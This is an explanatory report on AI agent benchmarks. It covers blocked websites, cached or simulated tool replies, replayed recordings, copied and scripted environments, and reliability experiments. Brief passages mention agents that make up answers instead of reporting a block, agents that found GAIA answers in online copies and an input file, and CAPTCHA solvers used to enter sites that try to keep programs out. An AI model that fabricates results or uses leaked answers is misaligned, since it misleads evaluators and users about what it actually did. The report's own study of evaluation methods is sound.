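Removing the tasks raised the agent's score because it had passed only 17 of them (16%), a lower rate than on the rest. Even 17 passes are surprising, though, since these tasks were removed as impossible, blocked or outdated. Some may have been possible after all, because the dictionary site let a few visits through and an agent can sometimes complete a task with old wording. The judge may also have passed some failed runs, as WebVoyager's original judging method, which it used, has done before.

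The removals seem reasonable. Pham-Dinh and colleagues chose which tasks to remove by website or wording, not by whether an agent had solved them, and tested every agent on the same 536 tasks. Comparisons between those agents are therefore fair, but the researchers warn that the scores can't be compared with scores on the full set.

WebVoyager evaluations can differ in more than the number of tasks. One paper moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years, so that December 2023 became December 2026. It also used GPT-4o as the judge because OpenAI had retired the model that WebVoyager originally used. Two papers can both report "WebVoyager" scores after using different tasks, dates and judges on different versions of the websites. A difference of five or ten points between their scores is weak evidence that one agent is better.

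On Online-Mind2Web, the same researchers removed 20 tasks on nine blocked sites, and the agent's score rose only from 25.7% (77 of 300) to 26.1% (73 of 280). The agent had therefore passed four of the 20 removed tasks, not much below its usual rate. The effect can be much larger for a strong agent. One that solved 270 of the 300 tasks and failed all 20 blocked ones would rise from 90.0% to 96.4%, an increase larger than the gap between OpenAI's score and Browser Use's.

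### Whether a blocked site should count

An agent that picks the wrong filter and an agent that never gets past a CAPTCHA both score zero. A better model may fix the first problem, but the second may need a different browser, a different internet connection or permission from the site's owner.

A September test by Browser Use (2026) shows how much access to websites depends on the browser and the connection. The company visited 100 websites protected against automated visitors, twice each, with several browsers. Its own cloud browser got in on 90.5% of visits and its commercial rivals on 73.5% to 82%. Ordinary Chrome, connected through a US proxy server, got in on 14%, and Chrome running without a visible window on 3%. Browser Use sells the cloud browser and chose sites that it had entered before, so the test favours it over its rivals. That choice does not easily explain the large gap between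 the commercial services and ordinary Chrome.

An agent's chance of success is the chance that it gets in multiplied by the chance that it then completes the task. Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks on sites that it can enter. On the sites in that test, it would succeed on about 72% of visits with Browser Use's browser and 11% with Chrome and the proxy. The model is the same in both cases, and a leaderboard that listed only its name would hide the cause of the difference. (Most websites are easier to enter than these, so the usual difference should be smaller.)

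The test itself can also cause blocks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address. On Online-Mind2Web they therefore ran only one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes before starting the next. A laboratory that sends 50 agents to the same shop in an hour may be blocked when a single customer would not be.

Any rule for sorting the failures afterwards is somewhat arbitrary. Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed a site if at least half of the runs there ended with the agent reporting a block. This removed Drugs.com, where 9 of 16 runs ended that way, but kept Apartments.com, where 5 of 16 did. The rule also relies on the agent to report the block. If the agent made up an answer instead, the run would count as an ordinary failure.

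Besides being blocked, agents can face other obstacles outside their control, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one such obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three other benchmarks, only one of which is a web test. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, so the agents might have failed anyway.

Whether a blocked site should count against the agent depends on what the score is for. A company that will run the agent in the same browser and on the same kind of connection as the test should count it, because the same block will stop the agent from doing what customers ask. A block in a laboratory may mean little for someone whose agent works in their own browser at home. A researcher who wants to know which of two models is better at using websites should leave out blocked sites and compare the models on the same remaining sites.

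Online-Mind2Web excluded heavily protected websites from the start, so even a score on all 300 tasks only indicates how well an agent would do on websites that mostly let agents in. A buyer whose staff need a site that blocks agents would have to test access to it separately.

Counting blocked sites also gives developers a reason to get past the blocks. Browser Use's access rate was 84% without its CAPTCHA solver and 90.5% with it, while Pham-Dinh and colleagues never tried to get past a check. A benchmark that gives full credit for tasks completed by getting past a check rewards the agent for entering sites whose owners tried to keep programs out. Some buyers won't want an agent that does this, so it would help if developers published the share of tasks on which the agent reached the site, its success rate on those tasks, and whether it used a solver.

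## Frozen and simulated test environments

Live services change between tests, so many developers use a frozen environment, in which they store, copy or simulate the tools or pages to keep conditions the same for every run. Each of these methods leaves out some part of real use.

### Stored replies and imitated ones

Guo and colleagues, who had found that more than half of ToolBench's API calls failed, put a "virtual API server" between the agent and the real services. The server keeps a cache, a store of replies to earlier calls, which held 164,980 replies by February 2024. It follows the same rule for every call:

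```
function reply(api, arguments):
    if cache has (api, arguments):
        return cache[api, arguments]
    answer = call the real API
    if the real API fails:
        answer = ask GPT-4 Turbo to imitate the API
    cache[api, arguments] = answer
    return answer
```

Suppose an agent asks a weather API for tomorrow's forecast in Lisbon. The server has no cached response to this call, so it tries the real API, which has shut down. GPT-4 Turbo then reads the API's documentation and up to five real calls from the cache, and writes a forecast of 18°C in the right format. The server stores the forecast and returns it. Every later agent that sends the same call also gets 18°C, so the test is repeatable. But if an agent sends "Lisbon, PT" instead of "Lisbon", the arguments are different, so the model writes a new forecast, which may be 24°C.

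The agent can't tell an invented forecast from a real one. The cache also handles actions badly because it holds only one reply per call. An agent that lists a customer's orders, cancels one and lists them again gets the first list both times.

To imitate real services more closely, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained a small model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 requests and replies from 7,437 APIs. Their results show that a plausible reply can be far from accurate. On successful calls to APIs outside the training data, GPT-4o rated how well each reply fitted the documentation and the request. It gave o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, 7.67 out of 10 and MirrorAPI 6.86. But MirrorAPI's replies were much closer to the real ones. They scored 35.6 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap in short runs of words, while o1-preview's scored 19.2. On APIs from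 its training data, MirrorAPI's BLEU scores were between 74 and 86, so it copies a known service much better than a new one.

The team also ran agents on 158 tasks with the real APIs and with imitations of them. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o as the imitator were much lower. This is good evidence for MirrorAPI, but it only covers working tools, because the team had dropped every task with an unavailable tool.

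MirrorAPI doesn't imitate the connection failures of real services, which can affect how agent designs compare. ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, has one design that follows a single line of steps and another that can backtrack and try a different route. On the original StableToolBench, the single-line design scored 33.9% and the backtracking design scored 46.6%. With a version of MirrorAPI in place of the tools, they scored 22.8% and 22.9%. Guo and colleagues suggest that backtracking helped less because fewer calls failed. They had also switched to a different grading model, so the environment may not explain the whole change.

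Even a simulator that returns errors may return the wrong ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with 50 real interactions on Lark, a workplace app. It finds that simulators built from documentation alone give generic error messages instead of the server's own codes. An agent might need those codes to correct its call.

### Replaying a recorded run

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses only real replies. This is the benchmark whose recorded calls had drifted two times in three when the team repeated them. A language model turns each recording of a successful run into a task. Agents that attempt the task get the recorded replies instead of reaching the live servers. Any call that isn't similar enough to a recorded one returns an error.

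The grader checks for the calls and values that a solution should produce. The task that compares Apple, Microsoft and Google has six such checkpoints. Five require a successful tool call, such as one that fetches a year of prices. The sixth requires certain words, including the companies' names, in the final message. The grader doesn't check the figures in that message, so it could pass an agent that fetched the right earnings but reported them wrongly. In some tasks the agent also fails if it does something forbidden, such as calling a destructive tool.

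The grader accepts either of two tools for getting the year of prices. The recorded agent used only one of them, so an agent that chose the other would apparently get an error, because no reply was recorded for it. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that replay fails any agent that takes a valid route missing from the recording. They accept this because live scoring would make a model's result depend on the day of the test.

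An agent's run can quickly diverge from the recording used to test it. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examines what happens when a different model takes over partway through a task. When the switch came early, a test based on the old recording would have judged 92% to 97% of the new model's decisions against a situation that no longer applied.

Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks, with three attempts at each. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks on all three attempts (a measure called pass^3), and the weakest solved 7.2%. 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The only Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were small ones, so 51% was not the limit of what agents could do in 2026.

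Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 58.9% of single attempts. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^3, the share of tasks it completed on all three attempts, would have been $0.589^3$, or about 20%. Its actual pass^3 was higher because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the tasks. In 104 of the 750 tasks, the original recording doesn't meet all the checkpoints. Leaving those tasks out raised every model's score by about six points and didn't change the models' ranking.

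To check the grader, annotators reviewed all 750 results from Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model the researchers ran on their own hardware. They gave 975 verdicts in total.

| | People passed the run | People failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed the run | 488 | 26 |
| Grader failed the run | 230 | 231 |

The grader agreed with human annotators on 74% of verdicts. The annotators confirmed 95% of its passes, but they also passed half of the runs it failed. The agent's success rate was 53% by the grader's verdicts and 74% by the annotators'.

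The paper's abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable. That figure measures how much the annotators agreed with one another about whether the grader was right. Agreement between the grader and people, calculated from the table using the same coefficient, is about 0.51.

Kamiński and colleagues argue that grading the final answers would have been worse, because annotators found only 79% of the reference answers fully correct, though 99% of the questions were valid. That is a good reason not to use those answers, but the effect scores may also be inaccurate, and the researchers describe them as lower bounds. They checked only one model's runs, so they don't know whether the grader is equally strict with all models. A model that tends to find its own routes could lose more points than the others.

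### Containers that still reach live services

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) freezes the software but leaves the data live. It packages 36 real MCP servers in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it depends on. It fixes the version of each container and restarts it between tasks, so one agent's changes don't affect the next. Because fixing the container also fixes the library version, it would probably have prevented the changed error messages that Chen and colleagues saw after reinstalling their servers.

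The servers in the containers still send requests to real web services. Bandi and colleagues say a re-run will behave identically except where those services' APIs have changed. They call their leaderboard a snapshot from May 2026 and warn that some tasks may become unsolvable or trivially easy. Using real services also exposes agents to rate limits and temporary errors, which imitations usually lack.

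The grader compares the agent's final answer with a list of factual claims, and the agent passes if its answer covers at least 75% of them. Drift could make those claims wrong, so the task writers had to choose facts that would stay true throughout the test, such as the contents of a 2024 paper's abstract.

Of 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark did best with 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. These figures aren't comparable with DynamicMCPBench's 51%, which comes from other tasks and models and requires three successes in a row. But the failures help show what a grader of effects can miss. A language model diagnosed about 6,900 of them and attributed roughly 20% to the agent misreading the tools' replies or combining them wrongly. A grader that checked only the tool calls might have passed many of those runs.

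### Copies of websites

Testers can also host their own copy of a website. WebArena is a well-known set of such sites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses it for tasks that involve collecting large amounts of information, which would keep changing on a live site.

A copied website also has to be reset after each attempt. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) restores the site's database from a read-only master copy, so if one agent buys the last pair of shoes, the next will still find them in stock. The grader can also inspect the database directly, which it couldn't do on someone else's website.

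Copies are often incomplete, though. *WebHarbor* (2026) explains that commercial sites are too large to rebuild in full and that a copy may look right but lack correct search, booking or payment functions. An agent that fails on such a copy might have succeeded on the original. Copies can also lack the interruptions found on real sites. *WebForge* (2026) points out that WebArena has no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. It adds them to its own generated sites, but the developers decide how often they happen.

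Many everyday requests require the agent to log in to an account. Live benchmarks rarely include such requests, so a copy that does can be closer to real use in this respect. Testers can create as many accounts as they like on a copy and let agents place orders without triggering real deliveries.

### Worlds that change by script

In most frozen environments, nothing happens unless the agent acts. *ARE* (2025) presents a platform from Meta where other events occur while the agent works. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses this platform to simulate a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools across 1,120 scenarios.

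In one scenario, a user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back. The user then tells it to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent looks for her answer in the chat app, but she replies by email. The agent has to notice the email, find the password and send it on.

The mother's email is a scheduled event. The script can set events to occur at a fixed time or after other events. The environment behaves identically whenever it has the same starting state and random seed. The grader compares only the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with the expected ones, so the agent can run any number of searches without affecting its grade. The grader's verdicts matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs.

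The clock keeps running while the model thinks, which lowered scores on tasks with deadlines. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on these tasks. When thinking time wasn't counted, its score on them rose to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A benchmark that pauses while the agent works, as τ-bench does, can't detect this weakness.

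A running clock also makes the test slightly less repeatable, because the same model may respond more slowly on a busy day and miss a deadline. Froger and colleagues adjust the clock for outages and rate limits, but the score still depends partly on how fast the provider's computers are.

A language model wrote the contents of the apps, and the other people in a scenario do only what the script specifies. A real mother whose child asked for a password might want to know why, or send an old one.

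### How repeatability selects the tools

Some developers leave out tools that would make results hard to repeat. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept 33 of 369 candidate MCP servers, or 9%. Servers had to be stable, work mainly with text and be stateless, which means that they keep nothing from one request to the next. The researchers rejected stateful servers to avoid having to set up the starting state, track every change and undo it afterwards. They required text because other kinds of output are harder to grade.

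These reasons are sensible, but together they limit the test to looking things up. A dictionary can pass the filter, but not a calendar, a shopping basket or an order system. Yusuf Rossi's keyboard exchange couldn't have happened in such a test, nor could most of the mistakes that cost a company money. The stability requirement also removes unreliable services, which agents may well encounter at work.

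The filter doesn't stop the answers from changing, because a stateless server can still return today's share price. For date-dependent questions, MCP-AgentBench's reference answers are those that were correct when the annotators wrote them.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,588 server configurations and kept 70 servers, after removing those that needed an access key or were poorly made. Leaving out servers that need a key makes the benchmark easy for others to run. However, it also excludes many of the tools that businesses would want to test, because an access key is often what connects an agent to a paid service or a company's private data.

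Testers also control which tools an agent sees. DynamicMCPBench gives each agent the tools its task requires plus eight others. Kamiński and colleagues tested four models on 150 tasks, instead giving them eight tools that a search program picked from the full catalogue of 1,168. The best model's single-attempt score fell from 54.0% to 30.7%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3. The search program found all the required tools for only 48% of the tasks. A company that connects its agent to a large catalogue can therefore expect a lower score than the leaderboard's, even with a strong model.

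### Fair comparison and realism

The main argument for freezing is that it makes comparisons fair. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same stored pages, changes in the web couldn't have contributed to the newer model's gain on BrowseComp. Freezing also makes it practical to study how agents cope with changes to websites. As *TimeWarp* (2026) notes, websites usually change over long periods, so a live study would need repeated experiments over months or years.

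The argument for live testing is that users will run the agent on the live services. If a booking site has added a login page since someone copied it, a perfect score on the copy is little help to a customer. Live scores may also be more stable than critics fear. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' claims against the web pages they cite, as those pages appear on the day of grading. It regraded the same runs of 77 tasks after 20 and 30 days, and the comparisons between agents stayed largely the same. A month is short, though, and regrading old runs doesn't show how the agents would do in new runs on the changed pages.

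Running the same tasks in frozen and live versions in the same week would show where the results differ. An agent that passes a task in the frozen version but fails it live may have met a block, an outage or a changed page. If it fails only the frozen version, it may have found a valid route that the recording lacks. Testers would need to run each task several times in both versions, because an agent's results can also vary by chance.

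Repeating both tests later would help show why scores change. If an unchanged agent scores 70% frozen and 62% live in March, then 70% and 50% in September, the 12-point fall in its live score comes from changes in the services. If a new model gains eight points on the frozen test but only one on the live test, its developers may have improved it mainly at the frozen tasks, for example by tuning it on them.

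The 158-task MirrorAPI experiment comes closest to this design, but the team ran it only once and only with working tools. DynamicMCPBench has a live mode, but its leaderboard doesn't use it. Anyone who runs both versions also needs a grader that is valid in both, so they can't use a stored answer key for data that changes.

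## Experiments that repeat, reword or alter the same task

Researchers can also run controlled experiments in a stored or simulated environment. They keep the task the same, change one condition, such as the wording of the request or the list of tools, and compare success rates. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the change caused it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest set of these experiments for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that each have one short correct answer and may require the agent to browse the web, read files or run code.

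### Repeating a task without changing anything

The simplest experiment is to run the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' sampling randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but the results still varied. Tiny rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can change one word of a model's output, which can then change the rest of the output.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page, gives this model an average success rate of 79.5% and an "outcome consistency" of 0.829. To calculate outcome consistency, the researchers take the share $p$ of attempts at each task that succeeded, work out

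$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and average the results over all the tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it passes half the time counts as 0.

These two figures are enough to estimate how many tasks GPT-5.5 passed every time. The paper gives five runs per task, but 79.5% only fits three runs per task (62 successes in 78). With three runs, a task with mixed results has a consistency score of 1/9, so an overall consistency of 0.829 means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.5 must have passed 18 or 19 tasks on all three attempts, which is 69% or 73%. Its single-attempt success rate is 6 to 10 percentage points higher than this all-attempts rate.

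The table also shows the same calculation for two older models, using Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Passed on all three attempts | Mixed results | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 1 to 3 of 26 tasks | 7 tasks | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 12 or 13 of 26 tasks | 6 tasks | 0.80 |
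| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 18 or 19 of 26 tasks | 5 tasks | 0.83 |

The gap was similar, at about 8 points, for Qwen3.7-Max on DynamicMCPBench. With more attempts per task the gap could only grow.

Agents are less consistent on GAIA. In the GAIA table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, so it had mixed results on more than 40% of the tasks. Many GAIA tasks use the live web, so changes in web pages may explain some of the inconsistency.

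An agent's cost and running time also vary between runs of the same task. Princeton's measure of resource consistency is based on how much these and similar quantities differ. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. The GAIA score corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average, so a company's budget based on one test run could be far too low or too high.

### Faults, new formats and new wording

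Rabanser and colleagues then changed the conditions in three ways. They placed a program between the agent and its tools that made 20% of calls go wrong, most often with a timeout or a server error. They changed the format by renaming fields and inputs and rearranging the tools' replies, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with abbreviations and typos.

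The robustness score for each change is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate with the change}}{\text{success rate without it}},\ 1\right)$$

so an agent that loses nothing scores 1. On GAIA, the 15 agents scored as follows.

| Change | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New format | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New wording | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Rewording the tasks lowered scores far more than the technical changes did. The agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA solved 68.5% of the original questions but only about 53% of the reworded ones, while faults and new formats lowered its score by almost nothing.

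Rewording matters less on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 lost none of its successes and GPT-5.2 lost 13%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid courses of action, so a slight misreading rarely makes it choose the wrong one. On GAIA, a similar misreading can lead to a completely different web search.

The result for faults is weaker than it looks, because the program that injected the faults also repaired most of them. According to the published outline of the code, it retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, and returned an error only if all three retries failed. The share of calls on which the agent saw an error was therefore only

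$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

or about 2%. An agent that made ten calls had about a 19% chance of seeing any error at all. So the experiment shows that agents cope with an occasional error, and tells us little about a day on which a fifth of all calls fail.

GPT-5.2 had the lowest fault score, 0.62, with its success rate on GAIA falling from 33.2% to about 21%. Such a large drop is odd given how rare the errors were, and faults did not lower the model's success rate on the airline tasks.

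The study also didn't measure what happens when a fault interrupts a job halfway, such as after the agent has cancelled one flight but before it has booked another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats recoverability as a separate quality for agents that act on outside systems.

A different weakness of the rewording experiment is that some rewordings changed the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A published rewording removes a step by naming Paris, and asks only for "recent census data". That version is easier, but others may have lost a detail that the agent needed. The only automatic filters the paper describes are for stray formatting and for rewordings shorter than ten characters. Wording clearly matters on GAIA, but the 0.82 may partly reflect bad rewordings.

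A robustness score slightly below 1 means little, because the formula caps the ratio at 1 and chance gains therefore can't offset chance losses in the average. GPT-5.5's score of 0.92 for new formats on the airline tasks reflects a loss of less than two tasks out of 26. A high score also doesn't mean an agent is useful. Claude 3 Haiku's average robustness on those tasks was 0.98, but it failed about four in five attempts.

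### Whether agents know when they have failed

An unreliable agent is less of a problem if it can identify the tasks it may have failed. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They grouped the tasks by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and actual success rate. The calibration score is 1 minus that gap. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33, which means its confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 67 points. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89.

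Good calibration alone won't help a company decide which cases to check. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. The study therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, but a company that used GPT-5.5's ratings to choose which cases to check would still miss many failures. On GAIA, newer models are better calibrated, but their discrimination hasn't noticeably improved.

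### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and a measure of how well an agent's confidence predicts its success into one reliability score. They conclude that this score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Reliability did lag behind accuracy on this measure, but the scale makes the lag look larger than it is. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the results of the two benchmarks. The least reliable agent scores 0.69 for reliability with an accuracy of only 16.7%, so another agent can score at most 0.31 higher on reliability. The most reliable agent scores 0.87, with an accuracy of 74.6%. That is 58% of the way from the least reliable agent's score to perfect reliability, and 70% of the way from its accuracy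 to perfect accuracy.

Someone deploying an agent may care more about how many tasks it passes on every attempt. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, that number rose by at least five of the 26 airline tasks, or 19 percentage points, keeping pace with average success, which also rose by 19 points. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, because a task that an agent always fails counts as much as one it always passes. The researchers defined it this way so that they could compare the consistency of strong and weak agents.

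These figures aren't comparable with those in the study's first version. Princeton has since corrected the consistency formula, which used to give zero to every task with mixed results. It also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through online copies and an input file that contained them.

### Adding, changing and removing tools

The format changes in the Princeton study did not change what each tool did. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed how often MCP tools change, also ran an experiment that altered the tools more deeply. They took 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools and used the language model DeepSeek-Chat to write 201 tasks for them. On average, a task takes four or five tool calls, and the agent chooses among about 26 tools.

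Claude Opus 4.5 then rewrote the servers' code over five rounds, choosing one of 11 kinds of change in each. Four kinds affect whole tools, for example by adding or removing one. Four mainly affect a tool's inputs, and three affect only the descriptions that agents read. Claude had instructions to keep the original functions working, and automated tests checked the new code.

Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and with the servers after three and five rounds. DeepSeek-Chat graded how well each model fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the models.

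| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −0.99 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −1.04 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −0.38 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −0.81 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +0.11 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +0.09 | +2.3% |

The paper's main figures, drops of 13.7% and 14.4%, are relative. Each is about one point on the ten-point scale, and neither means that the agent solved 14% fewer tasks. Scores fell for nine of the twelve models. The three whose scores rose slightly were all weak or middling to begin with, and the score of a model that rarely completes a task can't fall much.

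The changes also separated models that had scored almost the same with the original tools. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models began within 0.08 points of one another, with Opus the lowest of the three. After five rounds, Opus led by more than half a point.

Liu and colleagues averaged five evaluations and report the variance between them. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.05 with the original tools and 0.13 after five rounds. If the evaluations were independent, the standard error of the drop is

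$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.13}{5}} \approx 0.19$$

The drop of 0.99 is about five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The drop for Opus is less than twice its standard error of 0.21 and could be due to chance. However, "five independent evaluations" could mean five runs of the agent or five gradings of the same run. If the researchers only repeated the grading, these variances leave out how much the agent varies between runs, and all of the drops are less certain.

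Some kinds of change lowered scores much more than others. Liu and colleagues estimate a drop of 0.96 points from adding a tool, 0.90 from adding one and rewriting related descriptions to match, and 0.81 from rewriting a tool's description. Removing a tool lowered scores by only 0.13, and replacing one was associated with a gain of 0.10.

These estimates are rougher than those for the overall drops. Claude picked the changes to suit each server instead of assigning them at random, and when several changes affected the same task, the researchers divided the effect equally among them. "Removing" a tool also meant moving its essential functions into another tool, so the small effect is not evidence that agents would still perform well if a supplier dropped a function altogether.

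In one of the tasks, a harmless-looking change to a tool led the agent to give a worse answer. The user wanted to know which high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai were available on a certain morning. With the original tools, the agent entered the two city names in the ticket search and got every train between the cities. The new version of the search tool still accepted city names, but its description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched for trains between just one station in each city. It missed the trains from the other stations, and its score fell from 10 to 5.

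### Whether the new tools or the choice of tasks lowered the scores

The main experiment compares how well agents did the same tasks with two sets of tools. Liu and colleagues describe the results as a failure to adapt, but the agents had no earlier experience with the original tools, so they had no habits to unlearn. The original tools also had an advantage, because the researchers wrote the tasks for them and discarded tasks that seemed hard to solve with them.

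A second experiment, with real past versions of some servers, suggests that this advantage is important. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current tools and 6.63 with the historical ones, a fall of 12.3%. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the main result, but the agent did worse with older tools here and with newer ones in the main experiment. Older servers tend to have fewer tools, so extra tools are unlikely to explain both falls. A simpler explanation is that tasks suit the version they were written for. Testing this would require writing tasks for the altered tools and then running them on the originals.

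If a benchmark uses tasks that work well with this year's tools, agents may do worse on those tasks with next year's tools, even if the new tools are just as good.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a memory of useful routines, which raised its score with the altered tools from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of the loss. They don't report the effect with the original tools, so memory might improve the agent's performance generally, not just with the altered tools.

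### Old versions of the same websites

*TimeWarp* applies the same idea to websites. Its developers built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on archived pages from different periods of web design. The articles, products and goals stay the same, but the layout, the code and sometimes the necessary steps differ. Some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and one of the modern shops has pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six versions. The developers kept 103 goals for testing and used the rest for training.

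The effect of a redesign depends on how the agent views the page. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that reads text and images, solved between 20.4% and 27.8% of tasks when it read the page's code. When it used screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, it solved 2.6% on the oldest version and 21.4% on the fourth.

Each figure comes from about 309 attempts, so chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 6 points among six equally difficult versions. The 7.4-point spread for page code is therefore weak evidence that the version mattered, but the 18.8-point spread for screenshots is far too large to be due to chance. People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

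Training on a single version made agents brittle. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, before and after training on a stronger agent's recorded runs.

| Training | Version 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

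Training on the oldest version raised the model's score by one point on that version but lowered it by nine points on the fifth. A developer who tested only on the oldest version would have seen a small improvement. MindAct, which was trained on saved pages, showed a similar weakness on live sites.

Training a model on five versions raised its success on the unseen sixth by 6.7 points. Some of that gain may come from having about five times as many examples rather than from their variety.

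*TimeWarp* tested only small open models, so its results don't show how much a redesign would affect GPT-5.5 or a current Claude model. Its versions also differ from each other more than most redesigns change a site, since they span the history of the web. Screenshot-reading models may struggle with the oldest pages because they learned mostly from modern ones, in which case the results are little help in predicting how they would handle a site's next redesign.

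### Why agents can handle errors but not new interfaces

The Princeton study found that faults and format changes did little harm, but Liu and colleagues found that altered tools lowered most scores. Both findings can be right because these changes make different demands on the agent.

A timeout produces an error message, and the usual remedy for any tool is to try again. After a change of format, the replies contain the same facts and the renamed inputs serve the same purposes, so the agent can follow its usual plan with the new names. But a new tool or a reworded description can lead the agent to choose a different plan, and if that plan is worse, the agent gets no warning because each call still works. In the train task, for example, the ticket search returned a correct list of trains between two stations, so the agent saw no error.

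The types of mistake that Liu and colleagues found fit this account. As the tools changed, planning errors and errors in interpreting the tools' output each rose by about 35%, but badly formed calls and poor choices of tool did not increase significantly.

Differences in method may also explain some of the contrast. The agents in the Princeton study encountered very few faults, and the researchers note that they did not test new API versions or reorganised databases. The graders also differed, and a ten-point scale can register a slightly worse answer that a pass-or-fail grader would still accept.

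### How often each change happens

A controlled experiment can establish that a change lowers success. To predict performance in real use, one also has to know how often users meet the change. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its test tasks, unfamiliar wording lowers that to 70%, and altered tools lower it to 60%. If 90% of real requests have unfamiliar wording and 5% involve altered tools, the expected losses are

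$$0.90 \times 10 = 9 \text{ points} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 20 = 1 \text{ point}$$

Changes in wording reduce performance nine times as much overall as changes to tools, although each change to a tool reduces it twice as much as each change in wording. For a company that updates its tools every week, changes to tools could have the larger overall effect.

None of the three studies measured these frequencies. Liu and colleagues based their 11 kinds of change on real version histories, but used Claude to set how often each one was made. They also left out servers that need an access key, which they believe change more often because companies maintain them. In the Princeton study, the 20% fault rate was a setting in the program.

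Adding the two losses together also assumes that they don't affect each other. An agent might handle a vague request or a new set of tools by itself, but fail when it gets both at once. The experiments didn't combine new wording with new tools, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

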